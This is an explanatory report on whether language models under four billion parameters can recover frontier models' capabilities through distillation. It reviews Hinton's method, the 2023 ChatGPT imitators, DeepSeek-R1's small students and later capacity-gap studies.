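# Can a model under four billion parameters recover a frontier model's capabilities?

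## The claim and how to test it

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make cheaper models. In 2026 the leading American AI companies also came to treat it as a safety problem, because a student can acquire the teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards. One worry is that distillation could put the dangerous abilities of a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) into a model with under four billion parameters, which would fit on a laptop or phone.

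A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses a huge set of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. The first stage of training uses an enormous amount of ordinary text and produces a base model, which already has a lot of knowledge and skill. A student normally starts from a base model, so whatever it learns from the teacher adds to what it already had.

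### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked with image and speech classifiers and started from the observation that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers are informative. Given a picture of a BMW, a network may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities show which things the network treats as alike, which a plain label ("BMW") does not.

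To make use of the ratios, Hinton and colleagues changed the last step of the calculation. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each option. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities $q$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and raising it flattens the probabilities. Suppose a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 9 and Melbourne 1. At a temperature of 2, those figures become about 70, 22 and 7, which gives Sydney and Melbourne enough weight to affect the student's training.

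Training works by making a number called the loss as small as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard distillation loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P^{(T)}_{\text{student}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, P^{(1)}_{\text{student}}\big)$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term compares teacher and student at the raised temperature. It is the sum over all tokens in the vocabulary of $p \log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability and $q$ the student's, and it equals zero only when the two agree exactly. The CE (cross-entropy) term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct token $y$ at the ordinary temperature. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between matching the teacher and predicting the correct token, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their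 best results with most of the weight on matching the teacher. A higher temperature shrinks the KL term's gradient by roughly $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ restores it. Training a language model sums this loss over every token of a text.

The method worked well on handwritten digits. A teacher with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test images. A network with 800 units per layer made 146 when trained the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. But that student had about half as many parameters as its teacher, and shrinking a frontier model to fit on a laptop would require far more compression. When Hinton and colleagues cut the student to 30 units per layer, moderate temperatures beat high ones. They took this as a sign that a student much too small for its teacher can do better by ignoring some of the information in the teacher's logits.

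All of this requires the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get because companies that sell access to closed models return only text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation under this constraint, treats it as the normal situation when learning from GPT-5 or Claude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains how it changes the training target. Instead of probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, the student gets a single sampled token, "Canberra", and the target puts 100 per cent on that token and nothing on the others. The divergence then becomes cross-entropy, and distillation becomes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example texts, in this case written by the teacher.

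In principle, a student can approach a teacher's probabilities by training on enough samples of its text. A teacher that gives "Sydney" a probability of 9 per cent will write it in about nine samples out of a hundred. Text is a noisier and more expensive signal than the probabilities themselves. Extra sampling does not reveal text that the provider withholds, however. Many frontier models write out their reasoning in a trace before they answer, and companies typically obscure the full trace from users, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. These traces seem to be useful for training students. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, has a section on protecting them for the sake of cyber safety. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that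 the company trained students on coding and defensive security work, and those given exact traces outperformed those given summaries.

### Why four billion parameters

The four-billion threshold is based on memory. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so four billion parameters take 8 GB. Rounding each one to 4 bits reduces the total to 2 GB, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The model also needs some extra memory for the text it is processing, but a decent laptop can hold the 8 GB version and a modern phone can hold the 2 GB one. A model with a trillion parameters would take 500 GB even at 4 bits.

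A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close an abuser's account. It can't do any of this once the weights are public and people run the model on their own machines, whatever its size. A small model also removes the need for powerful hardware, which is expensive to buy or rent and, if rented, gives a cloud provider a chance to notice misuse. If the claim is true, a person could use a dangerous capability offline and nobody could withdraw it.

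Throughout this report, "under four billion" refers to total parameters, meaning all the numbers a model stores. Some models use only a fraction of these at a time. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks and runs only a few of them on each token. The parameters it uses for any one token are called active parameters. They largely determine how much calculation each token takes, while memory depends on the total. A model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters is quick for its size, but at 4 bits it still takes up 15 GB. One much-cited result on software bugs comes from a model with 3.6 billion active parameters, but its total is well above four billion, so it exceeds the limit used here.

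### What would count as recovery

Recovery means that the student performs within a stated margin of the frontier model on tasks held out of the student's training. On the narrowest reading of the claim, these tasks belong to one family, such as competition mathematics or spotting one type of programming error. A broader reading covers a whole domain, such as cyber work or biology. Cyber work includes finding flaws in unfamiliar software, judging which ones matter and completing a long job after early attempts fail. Biology requires many specific facts as well as reasoning. The broadest reading covers general ability, so the student must stay within the margin even on tasks that nobody picked in advance.

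Success on one family of tasks is weak evidence of broader capability, because whoever chooses the training prompts can devote all of a small student model's capacity to a single skill. The Frontier Model Forum lists targets ranging from mathematical reasoning to agentic coding (writing and running code over many steps without supervision) to general reasoning, and expects the choice to depend on the model's intended use.

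The readings may be connected. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports from the company's own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic's explanation is that a student that acquires general reasoning improves at nearly every task. If this holds for students of every size, filtering dangerous subjects out of a teacher's answers protects less than one would hope. But Anthropic gives neither a student size nor a score, and "can help achieve" is a much weaker claim than recovery. A student also needs facts to reason about, and a small model can store fewer of them.

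The frontier that a small model would have to match is high, and in cybersecurity it rose steeply in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a benchmark of cybersecurity problems, according to the Frontier Model Forum. In September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy. The rating means that Astra can, under the right conditions, find and exploit previously unknown flaws without human oversight (Fortune, 2026). When OpenAI tested it on 20 high-severity vulnerabilities, Astra outperformed the company's GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two new flaws. A student model that equals a teacher from 2023 or 2024 has recovered the frontier of that year, but its gap to Astra has yet to be measured.

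An outsider may also have to use a weaker model as the teacher, because developers can restrict access to their most advanced capabilities. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public, and as of September 2026 the company had seen no attempts to distil it. The distillation campaigns it detected all targeted models that anyone could buy access to.

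### The main positions

The frontier laboratories hold that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards, and that publishing such models would put the abilities beyond any single government's control. By October, Anthropic was complaining in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies had already released near-frontier models without proportionate safeguards. The laboratories also have money at stake. Toner (2026) pointed out in testimony to the US Senate that the Chinese firms accused of distillation were training direct competitors to the models they had queried. Those firms build large models, so their success would be weak evidence about what a student model with four billion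 parameters can do.

Another group of researchers starts with small models and reports that, with the right training, models of a few billion parameters do far better in mathematics, coding and bug-finding than their size would suggest. A third group studies how much a model can store. It argues that facts can't be compressed the way skills might be, because each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information and a teacher model can't raise that limit. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since a small model could match the frontier on one kind of puzzle and still lack most of what a working biologist knows.

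### Four questions for every case

A headline score cannot show which of these situations a study has found. Four questions help to sort them out:

1. What could the student do before training?
2. What was held out?
3. How many total parameters did it have?
4. Was it distilled from a frontier model?

A speech experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows why the starting point matters. They averaged the predictions of ten speech models, which classified 61.1 per cent of audio frames correctly, and distilled them into a single model that scored 60.8 per cent. A model of the same size, trained on the same data in the ordinary way, scored 58.9 per cent, so distillation closed more than 80 per cent of a gap of only 2.2 percentage points. The problem is larger with small language models, because a strong base model may already have most of the ability that researchers credit to the teacher.

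Held-out tests also need scrutiny. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training material. The student at first got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, but missed only 14 after they raised a single number, the network's bias towards answering "3". The student had therefore learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. But the teacher had seen many threes, and the researchers used the test itself to choose the size of the correction. With language models, the usual problem is that the base model was trained on much of the internet, which may include the test questions. Even if the questions are new, the student may have practised thousands of the same kind. Such a test is a fair measure of that task family but gives little evidence about the wider domain.

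The parameter count is the easiest of these things to check, as long as one uses the total. A model with 20 billion parameters may be worrying because it is cheap and freely available, but its success doesn't show whether four billion would have been enough.

It can be hard to tell whether a model was distilled from a frontier model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey on a site that hosts open models, describes training a small student from a large teacher as only one of several current uses of distillation. Many laboratories now train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distil them into one student of the same size. Sometimes a model serves as its own teacher. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay in a newsletter on AI research, calls distillation an industry standard and cites its author's own Olmo models, which learned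 from a mixture of open and closed models. Other small models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks itself and an automatic check rewards success. If a small model reaches a frontier score that way, it shows that small models can be very capable, and a frontier laboratory could not have prevented it by withholding its reasoning traces.

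## The 2023 attempts to imitate ChatGPT

The first wave of attempts to copy a frontier chatbot began in March 2023. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier, so anyone could collect a strong model's answers as training data. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, which were much better suited to training on those answers than earlier open models.

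*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the same generation as ChatGPT. The project cost less than $600. The five student authors compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They also warned that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

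Later that month, LMSYS released *Vicuna* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA that researchers from several universities had trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations posted by users on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS credited Vicuna with 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk pointing to the words "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4". GPT-4 had marked each model's answers to 80 questions, each out of ten, and Vicuna's total was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's. This is less impressive given that LLaMA-13B, Vicuna's base model, scored 74 per cent of ChatGPT's total (513 against 693) in a separate round of marking on the same questions.

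Few people repeated the caveat behind the asterisk. *Collaboration releases Vicuna*, a press release from MBZUAI, one of the universities involved, presented the model as evidence against the belief that more parameters bring better results. According to a LessWrong post on *Alpaca*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, thought people had not realised how much Stanford's cheap retraining mattered. Many in the technology industry came to expect closed models to lose their advantage soon.

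### Testing the imitators

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* two months after Vicuna. They trained their own imitation models so that they could vary the student and the data separately. Their base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the only one under the four-billion limit, and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data.

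Most of this data covered a broad mixture of things people asked ChatGPT. It included about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a public dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. The researchers also built a narrow dataset of 6,000 short questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

About 70 crowd workers then compared unlabelled answers from ChatGPT and a student on 255 prompts. The researchers had removed any prompt that closely resembled the training data. The workers rated about 70 per cent of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, which surprised the researchers. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT somewhat more.

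Gudibande and colleagues also used tests with definite answers: Natural Questions, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On all four, however, training on the broad mixture barely changed the 13-billion-parameter student's scores or lowered them, and adding more of the same data did not help.

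Data aimed at a single task worked much better. The conference version compares the two kinds of data on Natural Questions and on summarizing news articles. For the news task, the targeted data was ChatGPT's summaries of online posts. The summaries were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version.

| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions (%) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
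|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad mixture | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad mixture | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

The larger student, trained on targeted data, closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT on Natural Questions and half of the gap on summaries. The broad mixture also helped on summaries, and for the smaller student it did almost as well as the targeted data.

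The gain on Natural Questions probably did not come from new facts. Six thousand questions can cover only a small fraction of Wikipedia, and the test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words. Training a student to give short answers will therefore raise its score without adding to its knowledge, while training it to chat will lower its score. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the drops came from a conflict between conversational training and the format of the tests.

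### Copying style without gaining ability

The human ratings and the test scores can both be right. A raw base model often fails to follow instructions, so a student that stays on the subject already looks far better. The student also picks up the teacher's style quickly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13 per cent of the time, while a student did so 50 per cent of the time after training on 20 million tokens and 81 per cent after 150 million. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83 per cent of the time. The share of answers that sounded authoritative rose even faster, from 57 to 99 per cent after 20 million tokens.

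The students learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. Asked a technical question about machine learning, ChatGPT and the best student both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong. Most crowd workers have neither the expertise nor the time to catch such errors, so they reward fluency and confidence. This also explains why their ratings stopped improving as the training data grew, since the student had already learned most of the qualities they could judge.

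A better base model did help. Scores on the automatic tests rose steadily from the 1.5-billion-parameter student to the 13-billion one, and so did the ratings. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more by building stronger base models than by collecting more of ChatGPT's answers. However, the smallest student was GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and had far less pretraining than LLaMA. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of better pretraining, and it can't show how a well-trained laptop-sized model would have done.

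### Does fine-tuning only bring out what is there?

Gudibande and colleagues explained their results by arguing that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and skill from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning teaches it to use them. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data, so they thought it unreasonable to expect imitation to close the gap. *LIMA* (2023), published the same month, called a similar idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, fine-tuning mostly teaches format, and about a thousand good examples should be enough to teach it.

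For facts, the explanation has held up well. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first worked out what a Google model, PaLM 2-S, already knew. They asked it each question 170 times, with varying examples, and classed a fact as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and learning them made it less accurate on facts it already knew. When they trained it on unknown facts alone and stopped early, it still got 95.6 per cent of test questions right on facts it had known securely. When they continued until it had memorised the whole training set, that fell to 55.8 per cent, and its accuracy on other unknown facts was only 3.2 per cent.

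This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to transfer a frontier model's knowledge to a small student. The student can memorise the facts in the teacher's answers, but it may get worse at recalling facts it learned earlier, and it learns almost nothing about facts missing from those answers.

The explanation fits skills less well. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of worked examples in mathematics and other tasks. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". However, its training examples came from the same collections as its tests, so the improvement may not have spread to other kinds of task.

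Broad imitation can improve a small model's ability as well as its style, but ability takes much more data. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the Vicuna team's follow-up, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different amounts of ShareGPT data. Training on a selection of 3,000 conversations raised GPT-4's rating of the model's answers from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten, but raised its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3 per cent. With the full dataset, which had about 77 times as many tokens, the rating was barely higher at 6.00, but the MMLU score reached 47.1 per cent. That closed about a third of the original gap to GPT-3.5, which scored 70.0. Gudibande and colleagues saw no such rise with up to 150 million tokens, possibly because the two teams trained their models differently.

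Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) also found gains in *How Far Can Camels Go?* They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on twelve datasets. Training on ShareGPT conversations raised its score on school mathematics from 14.5 to 27.0 per cent, compared with ChatGPT's 76.0. It also cut the model's score on a multilingual test from 43.2 to 30.5. Alpaca's data lowered the mathematics score to 9.5. The best single dataset for mathematics was a collection of reasoning steps written by people, which raised the score to 40.0 without a teacher model. In direct reply to the "false promise" argument, Wang and colleagues said that imitation could bring significant improvements if the data covered a wide enough range of skills.

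Part of this dispute is about words, because "bringing out" an ability and "adding" one can look the same from outside. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a way to measure the difference. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$. The task's complexity, given the model, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model and reaches the target:

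$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program's length includes any training data or new weights it contains. If a short program is enough, most of the necessary information was already in the model. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this on mathematics, translation and instruction following, with models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes produced strong performance on some of the tasks. That is tiny compared with a three-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. But models fresh from pretraining typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while after further training much shorter programs reached the same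 scores. Pretraining put the ability within reach, and later training made it much easier to use. So a teacher could contribute more than Gudibande and colleagues allowed, provided that the base model is good enough.

### Better bases and fuller explanations

By that standard, the student models of 2023 were weak. Wang and colleagues gave the same training data to four base models of about 7 billion parameters each. Their average scores across six tests ranged from 22.2 for OPT, an older Meta model, to 45.7 for LLaMA-2, which was the same size as the original LLaMA but had twice as much pretraining text. On school mathematics, the original LLaMA rose from 10 to 25 per cent with this training, and LLaMA-2 rose from 12 to 37. A base model's score can therefore understate how much it is ready to learn. The 2023 failures are weak evidence of what a small student with a much stronger base could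 do, and later models such as VibeThinker-3B start from stronger bases.

Later results have strengthened the warning about human ratings. Raghavendra and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one on LIMA's 1,000 general chat examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The chat model solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics model 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the chat model's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics model's answers 0.24 per cent. A claim that a small model "feels like" a frontier model is therefore very little evidence that it has recovered the frontier model's capabilities.

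The early imitators' other weakness was their training data. Alpaca's example answers were short, and most ShareGPT conversations were ordinary chat, so the data contained many conclusions but little of the reasoning behind them. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers described in June 2023, was the first prominent attempt to fix this. It was trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were instructed to explain them step by step, and *TraceForge* (2026) counts it among the methods that learn from such traces. Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and roughly matched ChatGPT there, though it still trailed GPT-4. Orca also trained on millions of examples, far more than Vicuna, so the richer explanations can't account for all of the improvement.

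Orca also made style harder to separate from ability, because working through a problem in steps can correct a wrong answer in a way that a confident tone can't. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used logical connectives and human-sounding phrases about as often as its teacher did. The paper suggests that this borrowed style of reasoning is itself more effective. If so, a small student can gain real skill by imitation, as long as it is trained on the teacher's working and already has the knowledge that working requires.

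## Teaching small models with reasoning from large ones

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which has 671 billion total parameters, and six smaller models trained on R1's answers, including the reasoning steps. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. If the 2023 imitators failed because they weren't trained on detailed reasoning, these models should show how much that training helps.

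### DeepSeek's small students

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training set of 804,745 examples with about 5,355 tokens each. That makes 4.3 billion tokens, almost 30 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues tried. About half the examples were mathematics problems and a quarter were programming problems. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. It then trained the students on this text with supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

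DeepSeek tested them on AIME (a hard American school mathematics contest), MATH-500 (easier competition problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and two programming benchmarks. It compared the results with those of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
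|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2,029 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The 1.5B student beat GPT-4o in mathematics despite its small size, but it fell far short of its teacher, R1. It trailed R1 by 13 points on MATH-500, where R1's score was close to the maximum, and by 51 points on AIME. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its AIME score to 52.7 per cent, still well below R1's score from a single attempt. On the science questions, which require facts as well as reasoning, it scored 33.8 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

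DeepSeek reports that its 1.5B student solved 83.9 per cent of MATH-500 after distillation from R1, but not how many of those problems the model could already solve. It states that its distilled models outperform the original instruction-tuned versions, yet leaves those versions out of its table of results.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter base model from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, by reinforcement learning without a teacher for over 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, while the 32B student distilled from R1 scored 72.6. On LiveCodeBench the scores were 40.2 and 57.2. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is more effective for smaller models and takes less computing power.

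"Smaller" here means eight times the four-billion limit, and the cost comparison leaves out the expense of building R1. DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and both models' answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. But when DeepSeek applied the same general method to a 7B model specialised in mathematics, it reached 22.3 per cent, against 7.9 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The base model's earlier training seems to have mattered as much as its size.

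### The capacity gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that training on as much of the strongest available model's reasoning as possible, the approach DeepSeek's results suggest, often fails for the smallest students. A small student may learn less from a much stronger teacher than from a weaker one, a problem researchers call the capacity gap.

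Li and colleagues trained ten instruction-tuned students, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500. Their first comparison varied the length of the reasoning. Both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one wrote long traces full of second thoughts and the other wrote short, direct solutions. The second comparison varied the size of the teacher, 72 billion parameters against 3 billion. In each comparison they kept only the problems that both teachers had solved. A student's performance $P$ was its average score on five mathematics tests, and the two gaps are simple differences:

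$$\Delta_{\text{Long}} = P_{\text{Long}} - P_{\text{Short}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{Large}} = P_{\text{Large}} - P_{\text{Small}}$$

A negative gap means that the student did better with short traces, or with the small teacher. For example, after training on long traces, the 1.5B Qwen student scored 41.6, 63.8, 0, 17.5 and 12.3 on the five tests, an average of 27.0. After training on short traces, it scored 52.3, 71.7, 0, 27.5 and 19.4, an average of 34.2. Its long-trace gap is therefore −7.1 points, calculated from the unrounded averages.

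| Student | Long-trace gap | Large-teacher gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Llama 1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better on short traces, and every larger one did better on long traces. The pattern for teacher size is weaker, since both 3B students did slightly better with the large teacher. Some of these differences are also tiny. The AIME test has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer moves the five-test average by 0.67 points, which is more than the long-trace gap for the 3B Llama student. The result for the 1.5B student is more convincing because it did worse on four tests.

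Small students seem to learn to reconsider their reasoning but not to conclude it. In one example from Li and colleagues, a student trained on long traces kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped. Such students averaged 3,385 tokens per answer, compared with 576 after training on short traces. The words whose likelihood changed most were markers of style, such as "wait" and "but". Size alone did not explain the long-trace gap, which was much smaller for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics than for the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues therefore suspected that small students also lack the knowledge they need to follow a long argument.

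Li and colleagues addressed this by mixing the two kinds of data. With one long trace for every four short ones, the 3B Qwen student averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 on short traces alone and 40.3 on long traces alone. Its answers were longer than the short-trace student's but did not run on. Mixing large-teacher and small-teacher solutions in the same proportion gave an average of 45.8. Li and colleagues chose this ratio after trying several on the same five tests, which probably inflates the result a little.

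### Comparing students with their former selves

All of these figures compare one trained student with another, so they don't show whether training helped. Suppose a student scores 40 before any training, 34 after training on short traces, and 27 after training on long ones. Someone who saw only the last two scores would choose short traces, even though both datasets harmed the student and the best choice would have been to leave it alone.

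In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the mathematics experiments with the original data and settings, using six Qwen students from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested each student before training. Distillation made the student worse in most combinations of student and teacher, so the gaps in the original results largely reflected which dataset harmed the student less.

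The students were instruction-tuned models that could already reason fairly well, so they could learn little from a few thousand solutions to familiar kinds of problem. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not determine what caused the decline. Training may have made the students forget things, adopt an unsuitable style, or replace good habits with the teacher's worse ones. The researchers did find that performance declined less when training updated the students' weights fewer times.

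That finding casts doubt on the mixing remedy, because the mixed-data runs had used larger batches and so made only a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues ran ordinary distillation with equally large batches, training on the large teacher's solutions alone worked at least as well as training on the mixture. They tested only a 7B student and only the mixture of large and small teachers. Mixing long and short traces may still help a 3B student, but the published gain is no longer good evidence that it does.

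To study the capacity gap where distillation is useful, Kajitsuka and colleagues moved to BIG-Bench Hard. They chose 15 of its tasks on which the teachers had outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. They also dropped the rule that both teachers must have solved a problem. Someone choosing a teacher in practice would use every correct solution it produced, and a stronger teacher produces more of them. The table below averages their published scores over the 15 tasks. The scores before training cover all of each task's questions, usually 250, but the trained students were tested only on the 100 or so kept out of training, so small differences between scores before and after training mean little.

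| Student | Before training (%) | After 14B teacher (%) | After 72B teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23 | 50 | 45 |
| 1.5B | 35 | 67 | 70 |
| 3B | 48 | 75 | 77 |
| 7B | 67 | 78 | 80 |

The smallest student learned more from the weaker teacher, as the capacity gap predicts. The stronger teacher was better on average for students with 1.5 billion parameters or more. At every size, the choice of teacher mattered much less than whether the student was distilled at all.

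Individual tasks varied more. Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks where the weaker teacher produced better results with the smallest students but lost its advantage as students grew. Among the tasks where distillation reliably helped, they found this pattern in eight of eleven when the teachers differed in size, but in only two of ten when the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning traces. The pattern was clear in a task that involved working out when something happened from a person's schedule. The 0.5B student reached 78 per cent with the 14B teacher and 62 per cent with the 72B teacher, while the 3B student did about equally well with either.

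Students usually did better with a teacher that was far better at the task, mainly because it supplied more examples. On a task about closing brackets in the right order, the 14B teacher solved 49 of the training problems and the 72B teacher solved 90. The 1.5B student scored 14 per cent after learning from the 14B teacher and 49 per cent after learning from the 72B. When the researchers used only the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the student scored 12 per cent with either teacher.

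So the claim about teacher size holds only for very small students on some tasks, and a large difference in teacher skill can outweigh it. The claim about long traces is harder to judge. On average, the 0.5B student scored 2.2 points higher with the long-trace teacher than with the short-trace one, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. But these puzzles require little reasoning. The students trained on "long" traces wrote fewer than 450 tokens per answer, compared with more than 3,000 in the mathematics experiments, so they hardly faced the difficulty that Li and colleagues described.

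The amount of data may explain why DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned from long traces when others did not. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that a 1B model from Google's Gemma family fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy after training on 8,000 long traces. With more traces, every model tested began to recover, and larger models recovered faster and more fully. Li and colleagues trained on fewer than 8,000 examples and DeepSeek on 800,000, so the two groups may have observed different stages of this decline and recovery.

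On BIG-Bench Hard, the 3B student rose from 48 to 77 per cent, while the 72B teacher scored 89. Distillation therefore closed about 70 per cent of the gap with fewer than 130 worked examples per task. That is impressive, but the student had trained on all 15 tasks, and only the test questions were new. The researchers had also picked tasks with a wide gap, and the teacher was well short of the frontier even in 2025.

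### Matching the teacher to the student

Researchers have since mostly stopped looking for a single best teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five base models separately on each of eleven teachers' solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The 3B student did best with an 8B teacher, averaging 34.2 per cent on four tests, against 29.6 with R1. A 4B student did best with another 4B model, averaging 61.9 against 55.8 with R1. A 14B student did almost as well with R1 (77.1) as with its best teacher, a 32B model (77.4).

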